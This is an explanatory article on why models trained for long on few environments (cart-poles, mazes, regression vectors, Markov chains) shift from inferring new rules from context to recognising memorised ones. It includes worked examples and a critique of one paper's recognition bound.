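# Over-training on few environments: how models stop learning from context and start relying on memory

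## Learning from context, learning in weights, and what counts as an environment

A neural network that predicts sequences can draw on its context, the part of the current sequence it has already received, and on its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. In-context learning (ICL) is improvement that comes from information in the context, with the weights unchanged. In in-weights learning (IWL), training stores information about the data in the weights, and the model predicts from that. Since about 2022, several research groups have found that the balance between the two can shift during a single training run. A model first becomes good at working out unfamiliar rules from the context, then gets worse at it with more training on the same few sources of data.

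In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated cart-poles. A cart-pole is a standard test problem in control, in which a pole is hinged on a cart and pushes to the cart keep the pole from falling over. The models predicted how a cart-pole would move next, given its motion so far and the pushes it received. The cart-poles differed in gravity, cart mass, pole mass and pole length, which the models were not given and could only infer from the motion. One model trained on just four cart-poles. By the end of training, it predicted those four better than it had early in training, but it predicted cart-poles with other physics considerably worse.

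Each of the four cart-poles is an environment, a fixed source of training sequences. Many papers call this a "task". The early copy is a checkpoint, a set of weights saved at one point in training. An environment is seen if it supplied training data and unseen, or held-out, if it did not. A seen environment still counts as seen when it produces a new sequence, such as when one of the four training cart-poles starts from a new position.

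### Vectors, chains, mazes and characters as environments

Much of the evidence comes from problems very different from cart-pole. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup that many of them share. The experimenter draws a limited number of rules from a broad distribution and keeps the same ones throughout training. For each training sequence, the experimenter picks one of these rules at random and generates data from it. Tests then use either the same rules or new ones from the broad distribution. In the paper's simplest version, a rule is an urn that holds several types of ball in fixed proportions, and the model has to predict the next ball in a series of draws.

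In Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, the environment is a vector **w** of eight numbers. A sequence shows up to 16 pairs (**x**, y), where **x** is a random point in eight dimensions and

y = **w** · **x** + ε,

with ε a random error. All pairs in a sequence share one **w**, which the model never sees. It must predict each y from its **x** and the earlier pairs. This is ordinary regression: without the noise, eight pairs would normally be enough to pin down the eight numbers, and with noise a few more help.

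A Markov chain moves between a finite set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Park, Lubana and colleagues used chains with ten states in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), so each environment is a ten-by-ten table of transition probabilities. They trained models on between four and 2,048 chains. Each sequence is 512 states long, and a model can estimate the table from it by counting how often one state follows another.

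Wang and colleagues use mazes as their second test bed. Each environment is a particular layout of walls with its own textures and objects, and each sequence consists of camera images and the movements between them. The model predicts the next image. It largely has to learn a map from the context, because it can predict the view around a corner only if the context has already shown that corner or the maze is stored in its weights. A training maze still counts as seen when a second walk through it takes a different route.

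The labelled image class fits the pattern less neatly. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used handwritten characters from many alphabets, each labelled with a number. A sequence contains eight images with their labels, then a ninth that the model must label. Each character keeps the same label throughout training. To test in-context learning, they took characters from outside the training set and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 afresh in each sequence, so the model could get the answer only from the context. Each rule here pairs one character with one label, so a single sequence mixes several rules, whereas all the examples in a regression sequence share one **w**. Results from image classes therefore apply to cart-poles and mazes only by analogy.

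In all these settings, the number of environments is separate from the amount of data. The standard run of Raventós and colleagues has 500,000 training steps with 256 sequences in each, or 128 million different sequences in total. If the pool holds 64 regression vectors, the training set has only 64 environments, with about two million sequences from each.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

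*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) defines classical overfitting as memorising the specific examples in the training set at the expense of performance on new ones. The usual safeguard is a validation set, a portion of the data that the model does not train on. Training should stop when the error on the validation examples rises while the error on the training examples keeps falling.

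This safeguard can fail completely when there are few environments. In the regression and Markov-chain experiments, the computer generates new sequences at every step, so the model is unlikely to see the same one twice and has no fixed set of examples to memorise, yet the decline still happens. In a run with 128 chains, Park and colleagues saw the error drop at around 600 steps for both seen and unseen chains, then climb again for the unseen ones only. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same pattern with kernel regression, a simpler learning method that uses fixed features. They used 16 regression vectors and, instead of training for longer as other experiments do, increased the number of training sequences. As that number grew, error on new sequences from the 16 vectors kept falling, while error on new vectors fell and then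 rose.

Wang and colleagues instead collected a fixed set of cart-pole trajectories and trained on it for 100 passes, which left room for classical overfitting. But when they tested the model on independently sampled trajectories from the four seen cart-poles, the final model still did better than the early checkpoint. If the model also memorised individual trajectories, the harm was too small to undo its gains on the seen environments.

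Suppose an engineer trains a model on four cart-poles and holds out a random tenth of the trajectories for validation. The validation error measures performance on new trajectories from environments the model has already seen. That error keeps falling, so the engineer keeps training. Only a validation set made up of other cart-poles would reveal that the model is getting worse on environments it hasn't seen.

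This differs from ordinary overfitting in two more ways. First, more data of the same kind normally reduces overfitting, but when Raventós and colleagues gave their models more sequences per vector, with the number of vectors fixed and fairly small, the predictions moved further from the solution that works for all vectors. Second, a model that drifts towards memorising gets better at its training task. If the data come from four environments, a predictor that assumes those four are the only ones has the lowest possible error. Turnbull and Simon therefore describe the general solution as an underfitted version of the memorising one, which is the reverse of how people usually talk about overfitting.

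Some researchers still use the word "overfitting" here, but at the level of tasks. Meta-learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems to pick up new tasks quickly, and Rajendran and colleagues use the term "learner overfitting" for a system that makes good use of examples from its training tasks but cannot do so on new tasks. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) compares this to traditional overfitting, with tasks instead of samples as the smallest unit of training. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) likewise describes a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that first improves on held-out regression tasks and then overfits to the training tasks. This usage is reasonable, and it correctly implies that tests should hold out whole tasks. If each environment counts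 as one training example, a model trained on four cart-poles has seen only four examples. Its failure on a fifth is then unsurprising, and the remaining question is why the early checkpoint did relatively well.

### Two meanings of over-training

"Over-training" is also an ambiguous word. In work on language models, it usually means training a model on more text than is the most efficient use of computation for its size. With a given amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small model on more, and some ratio between the two gives the lowest training loss. The rule of thumb, from the Chinchilla model of 2022, is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Developers routinely go far beyond this because a smaller model costs less to run, which can justify spending more on its training, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Its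 example is LLaMA-3 8B, with roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) checked the published figures for 257 base models. Among models with one to ten billion parameters that use all of them for every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, 52 times the Chinchilla figure. Below one billion parameters, it was about 6,800.

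Over-training of this kind is a deliberate choice, and the loss normally keeps falling. Huang and colleagues found that validation loss was still going down after four passes through the same data, even in their runs with the least text per parameter.

Over-training on few environments is over-training in a second sense, in which training continues past the point where the model does best on unseen environments. The cart-pole model was over-trained in this way. In their regression runs, Raventós and colleagues use t\* for a closely related point, the step at which the model's predictions come closest to the general solution before moving away again. Finding such a point doesn't require knowing the parameter count or compute budget, but it does require a reference outside the training environments, such as a held-out set or, in regression, the known general solution.

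The two senses may still apply to the same model. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, pointed out that people who over-train small language models tacitly assume that in-context learning, once it appears, will persist as long as the training loss keeps falling. In their experiments it did not persist. But they used small transformers and sequences of labelled items, so their results don't show whether a language model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter has lost any of its in-context learning. Web text also comes from far more than four sources, and there is no agreed way to count them.

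### How the two kinds of learning overlap

A model can use ICL and IWL at the same time, as the over-trained cart-pole model does. Its weights contain the physics of four cart-poles, but the same push on the same cart produces different motion under different gravity, so the model still needs the context to tell which of the four it is dealing with. Wang and colleagues call this environment recognition. They contrast it with environment learning, in which the model estimates the current environment's rules from the context and needs no stored copy. Recognition also meets their formal condition for ICL, which is that predictions improve as the context grows. They nevertheless describe the change in the cart-pole model as a shift from reliance on ICL to reliance on IWL. A more exact description would be a shift from environment learning to environment recognition.

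Image classes are different because a character's label never changes during training, so a model could in principle rely on its weights alone. Even so, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that models ended up using both weights and context. Late in training, the model relied on the pairing of image and label in its weights, but it could use that pairing only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the context. Without that label, accuracy barely rose above chance.

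A single network can also learn in both ways. Chan and colleagues mostly saw a trade-off between the two, but they got both in one model when a few classes were very common and many were rare, roughly as words are in natural language. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this combination with a mathematical model that has two predictors and a gate. One predictor uses only the final query, the other combines only the labels in the context, and the gate sets the balance between them separately for each input. A network of this form can answer from its weights for a common item and from the context for a rare one.

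For an unseen cart-pole, how the model uses its context matters more than whether it uses it. A model that only recognises environments will use the context to find the stored cart-poles that fit best and predict with their physics, and a longer context will not give it the physics of the new one.

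## Two ways to use context: recognising a known environment and inferring a new one

Wang and colleagues write recognition and learning as two formulas for the probability of the next observation, o. In the cart-pole case, o is how the cart and pole move next. The present situation, q, is the current state and push. The context, C, is a longer record of motion and pushes from the same cart-pole.

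Recognition is a sum over the stored environments:

P(o | q, C) = Σₑ P(e | q, C) × Pₑ(o | q)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σₑ adds one term for each training environment e. P(e | q, C) is the probability that the sequence comes from environment e. Pₑ(o | q) is the prediction of the stored model of e, which the context does not change. Suppose the motion so far makes it 90% likely that this is the stored cart-pole with the long pole and 10% likely that it is the one with the heavy cart. The model then multiplies their stored predictions by 0.9 and 0.1 and adds the results.

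Learning does without e:

P(o | q, C) = P(q, o | C) / P(q | C)

The denominator is how often the situation q occurs, judging by the context, and the numerator is how often q occurs and is followed by o. If q came up ten times and the pole tipped left after seven of them, the estimate for tipping left is 0.7. At a minimum, the model memorises its own context. A cart-pole rarely returns to exactly the same state, so in practice the model also has to use what happened in similar situations, and the formula doesn't specify how. Learning also needs a lot of context, because the context has to cover the situations that matter, and a complex environment has more of them.

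### One calculation with two priors

Wurgaft and colleagues treat the two ways as a single Bayesian calculation with different starting assumptions. A Bayesian predictor begins with a prior, which is a probability for each possible environment before any data arrive. It multiplies each of these by the likelihood, the probability of the observed context in that environment, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The prediction is an average over environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

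The memorising predictor uses a prior that divides all the probability among the training environments. The generalising predictor uses as its prior the broad distribution from which the experimenter drew those environments. Under the first prior, an unseen environment has probability zero, and it stays at zero however long the context is, because updating multiplies the prior by a likelihood.

The generalising predictor is close to what Wang and colleagues call environment learning, but it still has a prior. It starts from what is typical of the broad distribution, which the context can then override. A model that infers new environments therefore also relies on its weights, both for its method of inference and for knowledge of what environments are usually like.

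For Markov chains, both predictors are easy to write down, as Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, do for chains with ten states. The memorising predictor weights each stored table by the probability it gives to the transitions seen so far, then averages the tables. The generalising predictor counts. If the current state has come up n times before, and a particular state followed it m times, the probability that this state comes next is

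(m + 1) / (n + 10).

With n = 20 and m = 7, this gives 8/30, or about 0.27. If the current state is new, each of the ten states gets 1/10. The added 1 and 10 come from the prior and matter less as the counts grow. Park and colleagues also describe a cruder version of each predictor, which uses only how often each state occurs and ignores their order.

### The same distinction under other names

Park and colleagues call the two approaches retrieval and inference, and add that both are Bayesian and differ only in the prior. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) uses "Bayesian task retrieval" and "extrapolative task learning". In regression, the memorising predictor is called dMMSE and the generalising one is ridge regression. Work on language models mostly uses "task recognition" and "task learning", from *What In-Context Learning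 "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023). These terms fit the two approaches less well than the others do.

| Source | Recognising a stored environment | Inferring a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Environment recognition | Environment learning |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
| Park and colleagues | Retrieval | Inference |
| Raventós and colleagues | dMMSE | Ridge regression |
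| Yan and colleagues | Bayesian task retrieval | Extrapolative task learning |
| Pan and colleagues | Task recognition (narrower) | Task learning (broader) |

Pan and colleagues define task recognition as identifying a task from the inputs and the labels separately, without using which label belongs to which input. A model can recognise a prompt full of film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" as sentiment classification even if half the labels are wrong. They therefore measured recognition by giving the examples random labels. A model can't recognise a cart-pole this way, because it has to match each push with the motion it produced to infer the cart's mass.

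To measure task learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that the model had to use the pairing of inputs and labels. They concede that a model could pass this test by mapping the pattern back to something it learned in pretraining, which they say might count as an advanced form of task recognition. A language model's good results on "task learning" are therefore weaker evidence of environment learning than the name suggests. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) defines task recognition in a way that fits environment recognition better: the model works out from the examples which task it faces, then solves it using only knowledge from pretraining. But the paper also tests for recognition with random labels.

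Lee (2025), in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, gives the same two terms yet another meaning. Lee studies a very simple transformer with two trainable numbers. One controls how much the model relies on the average of all training tasks ("task recognition"), and the other controls how much it relies on the examples in the context ("task learning"). Late in training, the first shrinks towards zero and the second grows. This is compatible with the cart-pole result, even though it looks like the reverse, because Lee's model can store an average but not individual tasks. Turnbull and Simon point out that models with this kind of simplified attention cannot represent the memorising solution.

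Some evidence suggests that trained networks contain two separate processes. Gibson and colleagues traced which parts of a small transformer mattered for its predictions about Markov chains. When it generalised, one layer of attention (the component that moves information between positions in a sequence) found earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieved what had followed them. When it memorised, the network pooled the whole sequence into an internal summary of which chain had produced it, and later layers used that summary to produce the stored transition probabilities. Yan and colleagues found both modes in a single model. For sequences from training tasks, its internal state was close to a weighted average of one stored direction per task, with weights that approximated the posterior probability of each task. For new tasks, it used directions almost at right angles to these.

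In language models, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports separate groups of attention heads for the two abilities. Removing the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy. The separation may not be absolute, since Gibson and colleagues also showed that a memorising-type circuit can generalise with a suitable architecture.

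### The formulas for regression

The two predictors are easiest to compare by hand in regression. Here **w**ᵢ are the training vectors, (**x**ⱼ, yⱼ) are the pairs in the context and σ² is the noise variance. Both predictors compute an estimate **ŵ** of the vector that generated the context, then predict **ŵ** · **x** for a new input **x**.

The name dMMSE stands for "discrete minimum mean squared error". Its estimate is a weighted average of the training vectors:

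**ŵ** = Σᵢ sᵢ**w**ᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

sᵢ = exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − **w**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ)² / 2σ² )

The index i runs over the training vectors and j over the pairs in the context. The term in brackets is the error that training vector i makes on pair j. The score sᵢ is 1 for a vector that fits every pair perfectly and falls towards zero as the sum of its squared errors grows. It falls faster when σ² is small, because noise is then less likely to explain an error. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives weights that add up to one.

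Ridge regression uses no stored vectors:

**ŵ** = (**X**ᵀ**X** + σ²**I**)⁻¹ **X**ᵀ**y**

**X** is a table with one row for each input so far, and **y** is the list of outputs. ᵀ swaps rows and columns, ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing, and **I** is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without σ²**I**, the formula would be ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. That term pulls the estimate towards zero, which suits the broad distribution because it is a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance one for each component.

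Raventós and colleagues derive both formulas from the fact that the prediction that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible outputs, weighted by their probability given the context. Averaging over the finite set of training vectors gives dMMSE, and averaging over the normal distribution gives ridge, so each is exactly optimal for its own population of environments. They differ even before the first pair arrives, when dMMSE uses the mean of the training vectors and ridge uses zero.

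### Two stored slopes and an unseen one

In the smallest case, the vector is a single number, the slope of a line through the origin. The training slopes are −1 and +1, and σ² = 0.25. The context has three points at x = 1, and by chance none contains noise.

Suppose the true slope is 2, so that each y is 2. With one-dimensional inputs, the ridge formula divides the sum of the products xy by 0.25 plus the sum of the x², which gives 6/3.25, or about 1.85. For the memorising predictor, the stored slope +1 misses each point by 1, so its squared errors add up to 3 and its score is e⁻⁶. The stored slope −1 misses each point by 3, so its squared errors add up to 27 and its score is e⁻⁵⁴. The first score is e⁴⁸ times the second, so the weighted average of the two slopes is almost exactly 1.

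Neither stored slope fits these points well; the better one scores only 0.0025 out of a possible 1. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores discards that information, so the better slope gets practically all the weight, just as a perfect match would.

With 100 such points, ridge gives 200/100.25, or 1.995, and the memorising predictor still gives 1.

If the true slope is instead 1, which the memorising predictor has stored, that predictor is more accurate than ridge. The slope +1 fits perfectly and scores 1, while −1 scores e⁻²⁴. The memorising estimate is off by less than one part in ten billion, while ridge gives 3/3.25, or 0.92. Even after a single point, the memorising predictor gives 0.999 and ridge gives 0.80.

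| True slope | Points at x = 1 | Memorising predictor | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (seen) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 (seen) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 (unseen) | 3 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 2 (unseen) | 100 | 1.00 | 1.995 |
| 0.2 (unseen) | 3 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

### What the training objective favours

Training measures error only on sequences from the training environments, where the memorising predictor has lower error than ridge. Using noise-free points understates ridge's error. With ordinary noise on the three points and a true slope of 1, ridge's average squared error in the slope is about 0.077, and the memorising predictor's is below 0.001.

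The advantage is largest when there is little context, because choosing between two known slopes takes less evidence than measuring an unknown one. Short contexts also make up a good part of training. Raventós and colleagues average the loss over all 16 positions in a sequence, and at half of these the model has seen fewer than eight pairs, too few to determine eight unknown numbers. A few pairs are usually enough to identify one vector from a short list.

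Gibson and colleagues measured the same gap for Markov chains. With 128 training chains, the memorising predictor was close to its best after about 100 states, while the generalising predictor needed about 10,000 states to become comparable. Their training sequences were typically 256 states long, so the memorising predictor was ahead throughout a sequence.

### The error that more context cannot remove

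On unseen environments, the generalising predictor's error keeps shrinking as the context grows. The memorising predictor's error settles at the distance to the closest environment it has stored. For a true slope of 2, that distance is 1, even after a million points. Wang and colleagues call this remaining error the best-matching error, and it is the part of their bound for recognition that a longer context does not reduce.

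More context can even make predictions worse. Park and colleagues note that retrieval does worse than inference on unseen chains, especially when the context is long. The last row of the table gives an example. With a true slope of 0.2 and no points yet, the memorising predictor averages its two stored slopes, −1 and +1, and gets 0, which is off by only 0.2. Three points make +1, the closer stored slope, far more likely than −1, so the estimate jumps to 0.98 and the error grows to 0.78.

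### Why generalisation is a puzzle at all

For any finite number of training environments, the memorising predictor has a lower training loss than the generalising predictor. Adding environments narrows the gap, because a larger sample more closely resembles the distribution it came from.

A model trained to minimise this loss should therefore treat every new sequence as coming from a training environment. Turnbull and Simon call generalisation under these conditions "rather paradoxical", but models do generalise. When trained on enough vectors, the transformers in Raventós and colleagues' study came close to ridge on vectors they had never seen, even though dMMSE would have given them a lower training loss.

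Raventós and colleagues tested whether these transformers were still memorising, but imprecisely, because they had too many vectors to store. A blurred memory of thousands of vectors could look like knowledge of the whole distribution. For the test, they replaced each stored vector in dMMSE with a cloud of nearby vectors and chose the cloud size that worked best on unseen ones. The blurring helped, but the transformer still did better.

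Turnbull and Simon point out that the same puzzle arises with image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures, and a model at the exact optimum of its training objective could only reproduce the training images. A model that produces new images must therefore have stopped short of that optimum.

Wurgaft and colleagues split the puzzle into three questions. The first is why a model learns a solution with a higher training loss. The second is why that imperfect solution is the one that matches the process behind the environments. Limited capacity could explain why the model fails to memorise, but not, by itself, why it learns this particular solution instead. The third is why the model learns this solution first and later loses it. Several proposed answers are based on the idea that the generalising solution is simpler and so easier to learn early. The third question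 is the one that bears on over-training, and the four-cart-pole model is an example of it.

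## Cart-poles and mazes: an early checkpoint compared with an over-trained one

A world model learns to predict how an environment responds to actions. It takes recent observations and a proposed action and predicts the next observation, so an agent can compare actions before trying any. Most world models stop adapting when training ends, so in an unfamiliar environment they keep making the same mistakes until someone retrains them. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that could correct itself from context alone. They posted the first version of their paper in September 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

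### Equal data from one, four, 16 or 8,000 cart-poles

The experimenters drew the physics of the cart-poles from two ranges, a narrow one around the standard cart-pole (Scope 1) and a larger one that excludes Scope 1 (Scope 2). For each cart-pole, they trained a controller to balance the pole, then recorded it with random noise mixed into its actions. Without the noise, a good controller would rarely let the pole tip far, and the model would have little chance to learn what happens when it does.

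The experiment compares five models, each trained on a different set of cart-poles: the standard one alone, four from both scopes, 16 from both scopes, 8,000 from Scope 1, or 8,000 from both scopes. Each training set has 25.6 million time steps, in trajectories of 200 steps, so the amount of data should not explain any differences between the models. The three test sets contain new trajectories from the four seen cart-poles, 256 unseen cart-poles from Scope 1, and 256 unseen cart-poles from Scope 2.

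The models trained on one or four cart-poles predicted well only what they had already seen. The model trained on 8,000 cart-poles from both scopes was clearly the best on unseen ones. The model trained on 16 from both scopes performed about as well as the one trained on 8,000 from Scope 1, so a wider range of physics made up for having 500 times fewer cart-poles.

The best model, which was more broadly trained, did worse than the four-environment model at the start of a sequence and needed more than ten steps of context to overtake it. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a related paper on agents, likewise reports that broader generalisation may require more varied tasks and longer adaptation.

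The trajectory counts in the cart-pole paper don't agree. The main text gives 96,000 trajectories for the one-environment model and 24,000 per cart-pole for the four-environment model, while the appendix gives 128,000 and 32,000. Only the appendix figures add up to 25.6 million steps. If the main text is right, these two models had a quarter less data than the others. That difference is too small to explain why predictions were good on seen cart-poles and bad on others. It also doesn't affect the comparison of checkpoints, since they come from the same run.

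### The early checkpoint

To isolate the effect of long training, Wang and colleagues ran an early checkpoint of the four-environment model on all the test environments. It beat the final model on unseen cart-poles by a "considerable margin" but did worse on the seen ones. The comparison is clean in that the two checkpoints share the same architecture, four cart-poles and recordings, and differ only in how long they trained.

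This is still only one comparison. The paper shows the gap as curves in a figure and describes the checkpoint only as "early-stage". It doesn't include a series of checkpoints to show when the decline began, or report repeating the run with a different random start. An early checkpoint of a model trained on 8,000 environments would have been a useful control. If the small number of environments causes the harm, long training should do little or no harm to that model.

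Wang and colleagues read the change as a move away from in-context learning, but the early checkpoint could also have done better on unseen cart-poles because its memories of the four training ones were still vague. In the earlier example with a true slope of 0.2, averaging the two stored slopes came closer than confidently choosing +1, and it required no learning of the new slope.

Testing with a longer context would distinguish the two explanations. If the early checkpoint infers new physics, its error on an unseen cart-pole should keep falling as the context grows, until it is lower than any mixture of the four stored cart-poles could achieve. If it only vaguely recognises the stored cart-poles, I would expect its error to level off, or even rise as it settles on one of them.

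### What the theorem bounds

Wang and colleagues explain their results with upper bounds on the error of recognition and of learning in an unseen environment. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Theorem 1 gives

recognition error ≤ min{ α(N − 1) / (3√T) + B, W }

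learning error ≤ √( 2 |O| |S| |A| log(4|O|/δ) ) / √T

T is the length of the context and N is the number of training environments. |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and the bound may fail with probability δ. The theorem assumes that |O|, |S| and |A| are finite, that the context covers all state-action pairs evenly, and that the model estimates the current state perfectly.

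The term α(N − 1) / (3√T) is the identification error, which is the error from picking the wrong stored environment. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with more context. The factor α is large when two environments are nearly identical but differ sharply in a few places. For example, if two mazes differ only in one doorway, most of a walk through either gives no clue to which one it is.

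B is the best-matching error. W is the worst-matching error, the distance to the least similar stored environment, and is the largest error recognition can make. If all the training cart-poles are much alike, W is small, and even picking a stored environment at random gives a small error. Training then hardly rewards the model for using the context, either to recognise environments or to learn them.

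The learning bound depends on the complexity of the environment, |O||S||A|, because the model has to observe what each action does in each state. It does not depend on N or B. Both the learning bound and the identification error shrink as T^(−1/2), so quadrupling the context halves them.

The learning bound is loose. In a toy world with ten states, ten observations and two actions, and with δ = 0.05, it is about 52/√T. It stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the context is about 2,700 steps long. The theorem also requires a minimum context of about 11,800 steps in this case. The cart-pole trajectories have 200 steps, so the theorem can at best suggest which quantities matter in that experiment.

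### What is proved and what is conjectured

Theorem 1 concerns models already "sufficiently optimized" on their training environments. Training time doesn't appear in it, so it can't show that longer training changes how a model predicts. Wang and colleagues add that claim as a hypothesis. They suggest that early in training, the weights hold poor copies of the training environments, which makes recognition inaccurate and pushes the model towards learning from context. As the copies improve, the best-matching error on seen environments drops to nearly zero and the model may go back to recognition. They cite the fading of in-context learning in image-label experiments as a precedent. In their conference slides, they list over-training among the insights from the theory, without calling it a hypothesis.

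The slides are more explicit about another assumption, that a model "chooses" whichever mode has the lower upper bound. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the real error can be far below its bound. For example, with stored slopes of −1 and +1, one of which is the true slope, and noise variance 0.25, the recognition bound after 100 points at x = 1 is 0.033, but the actual probability of confusing the two slopes is below 10⁻⁸⁰.

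This matters for the paper's claim that many training environments favour learning. For any fixed set of environments that can be told apart from context, the probability of a wrong identification falls exponentially with context length, while the learning bound falls only as T^(−1/2). Recognition should therefore outperform learning on the training environments once the context is long enough, whether there are four of them or 8,000. This agrees with the earlier result that the memorising predictor always has the lower training loss. If a model trained on 8,000 cart-poles still learns new ones, the reason is probably that 8,000 cart-poles are hard to store and tell apart, or that training doesn't get that far, and the bounds don't account for either.

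### Errors in the proof of the recognition bound

The proof bounds the probability that a wrong stored environment fits the context better than the right one by exp(−TΔ), where Δ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two environments. KL divergence measures how strongly each observation, on average, favours the distribution it came from over another. The proof labels this step a Chernoff bound, but the exponent is wrong.

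According to *Applications of Information Theory* (2016), KL divergence is the right exponent when a tester fixes the probability of one kind of mistake and minimises the other. When both kinds count, the right exponent is the Chernoff information, which also applies to a recogniser that picks the best fit. Nielsen (2022), in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, describes Chernoff information as a symmetrised form of KL divergence. It is never larger than the KL divergence in either direction, so the proof, which uses KL divergence as the exponent, makes mistakes look rarer than they are.

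In the example with two slopes, the KL divergence is 8 per point and the Chernoff information is 2. After one point, the proof's formula gives an upper bound of e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, on the probability of picking the wrong slope. The actual probability is 2.3%, about 70 times as high.

The T^(−1/2) rate still holds after a correction to the published proof. If the predictions of two stored environments differ by d in total variation, the probability of confusing them is at most exp(−Td²/2), and confusing them adds an error of d. The product of this bound and d is largest at d = 1/√T, where it equals 0.61/√T. The published proof has 0.30/√T at this point, so the correction roughly doubles the constant, at least for the average error over situations.

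A second problem is harder to repair. The proof treats the context as coming from the best-matching stored environment, when it actually comes from the unseen one. It also assumes that the environment that best fits the context is the closest in total variation, which need not be true. Suppose an unseen coin lands heads 1% of the time, and the model has stored two coins, one that lands heads 10% of the time and one that lands heads once in a billion tosses. The one-in-a-billion coin is closer to the unseen coin, at a distance of 0.01 against 0.09. But 10,000 tosses of the unseen coin will produce about 100 heads, which is practically impossible with the one-in-a-billion coin, so the recogniser picks the 10% coin. Its error stays at 0.09, above the theorem's limit of about 0.013.

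The recognition bound is therefore false as stated, although the idea behind it is correct. A recogniser has some error on unseen environments that more context can't remove, and the example shows that this error can be larger than B.

### Testing the best-matching error on 130 cart-poles

Wang and colleagues also looked for the best-matching error in their trained models. For each of 130 unseen cart-poles, they computed the error from predicting its motion with the true physics of each training cart-pole. The smallest of these errors is the best-matching error. They plotted it against the model's actual error after more than 100 steps of context, when identification should be nearly complete.

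If a model only picks the most similar stored cart-pole, its error should be about equal to the best-matching error. For the four-environment model, the upper edge of the scatter lay close to the line where the two errors are equal. With more training environments, the upper edge moved further below this line, even though a larger training set contains closer matches and a model therefore needs a lower error to fall below it.

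This is better evidence for recognition than a gap between seen and unseen cart-poles, because it predicts how large the error will be on each unseen one. It is weaker evidence for learning, because a model can also beat the best single match by blending stored cart-poles. For example, if the true slope is 0 and the stored slopes are −1 and +1, their average is exactly right, while either one alone is off by 1. Wang and colleagues describe the plot as a comparison between different numbers of environments. The same plot for the early checkpoint would directly test their account of over-training.

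### Mazes: 128 layouts against 32,000

The maze experiment has the same purpose. The mazes lie on a 15-by-15 grid and vary in layout, textures, objects, room size and camera. One training set has 128 mazes and another has 32,000. Each set contains 320 million frames, divided into walks of 10,000 frames, which works out to 250 walks per maze in the smaller set and one per maze in the larger.

Wang and colleagues built a model called L2World for such long sequences. It compresses each frame into a single vector and uses linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory instead of reprocessing the whole history at every step.

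They score the predicted frames by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). With pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error).

The table gives the PSNR for the next frame after T frames of context, where higher is better. A gain of 3 dB halves the squared error, and 10 dB cuts it to a tenth. The table includes the world model from Dreamer-v3, an established system that Wang and colleagues trained on the same mazes.

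| Model and number of training mazes | Test mazes | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2World, 128 | Seen | 18.54 | 20.86 | 23.32 | 25.65 | 26.00 |
| L2World, 128 | Unseen | 17.54 | 19.43 | 20.96 | 21.54 | 21.52 |
| L2World, 32,000 | Seen | 16.80 | 20.97 | 23.11 | 24.65 | 25.05 |
| L2World, 32,000 | Unseen | 16.37 | 21.24 | 23.17 | 24.66 | 24.65 |
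| Dreamer-v3, 128 | Seen | 17.13 | 20.64 | 21.83 | 22.20 | 22.43 |
| Dreamer-v3, 128 | Unseen | 14.26 | 14.54 | 14.09 | 13.46 | 13.50 |

At 10,000 frames, the L2World model trained on 128 mazes is the best on seen mazes, at 26.00 dB, but reaches only 21.52 dB on unseen ones, where its squared error is 2.8 times as large. The model trained on 32,000 mazes reaches 25.05 dB on seen mazes and 24.65 dB on unseen ones, a difference of about 9% in squared error.

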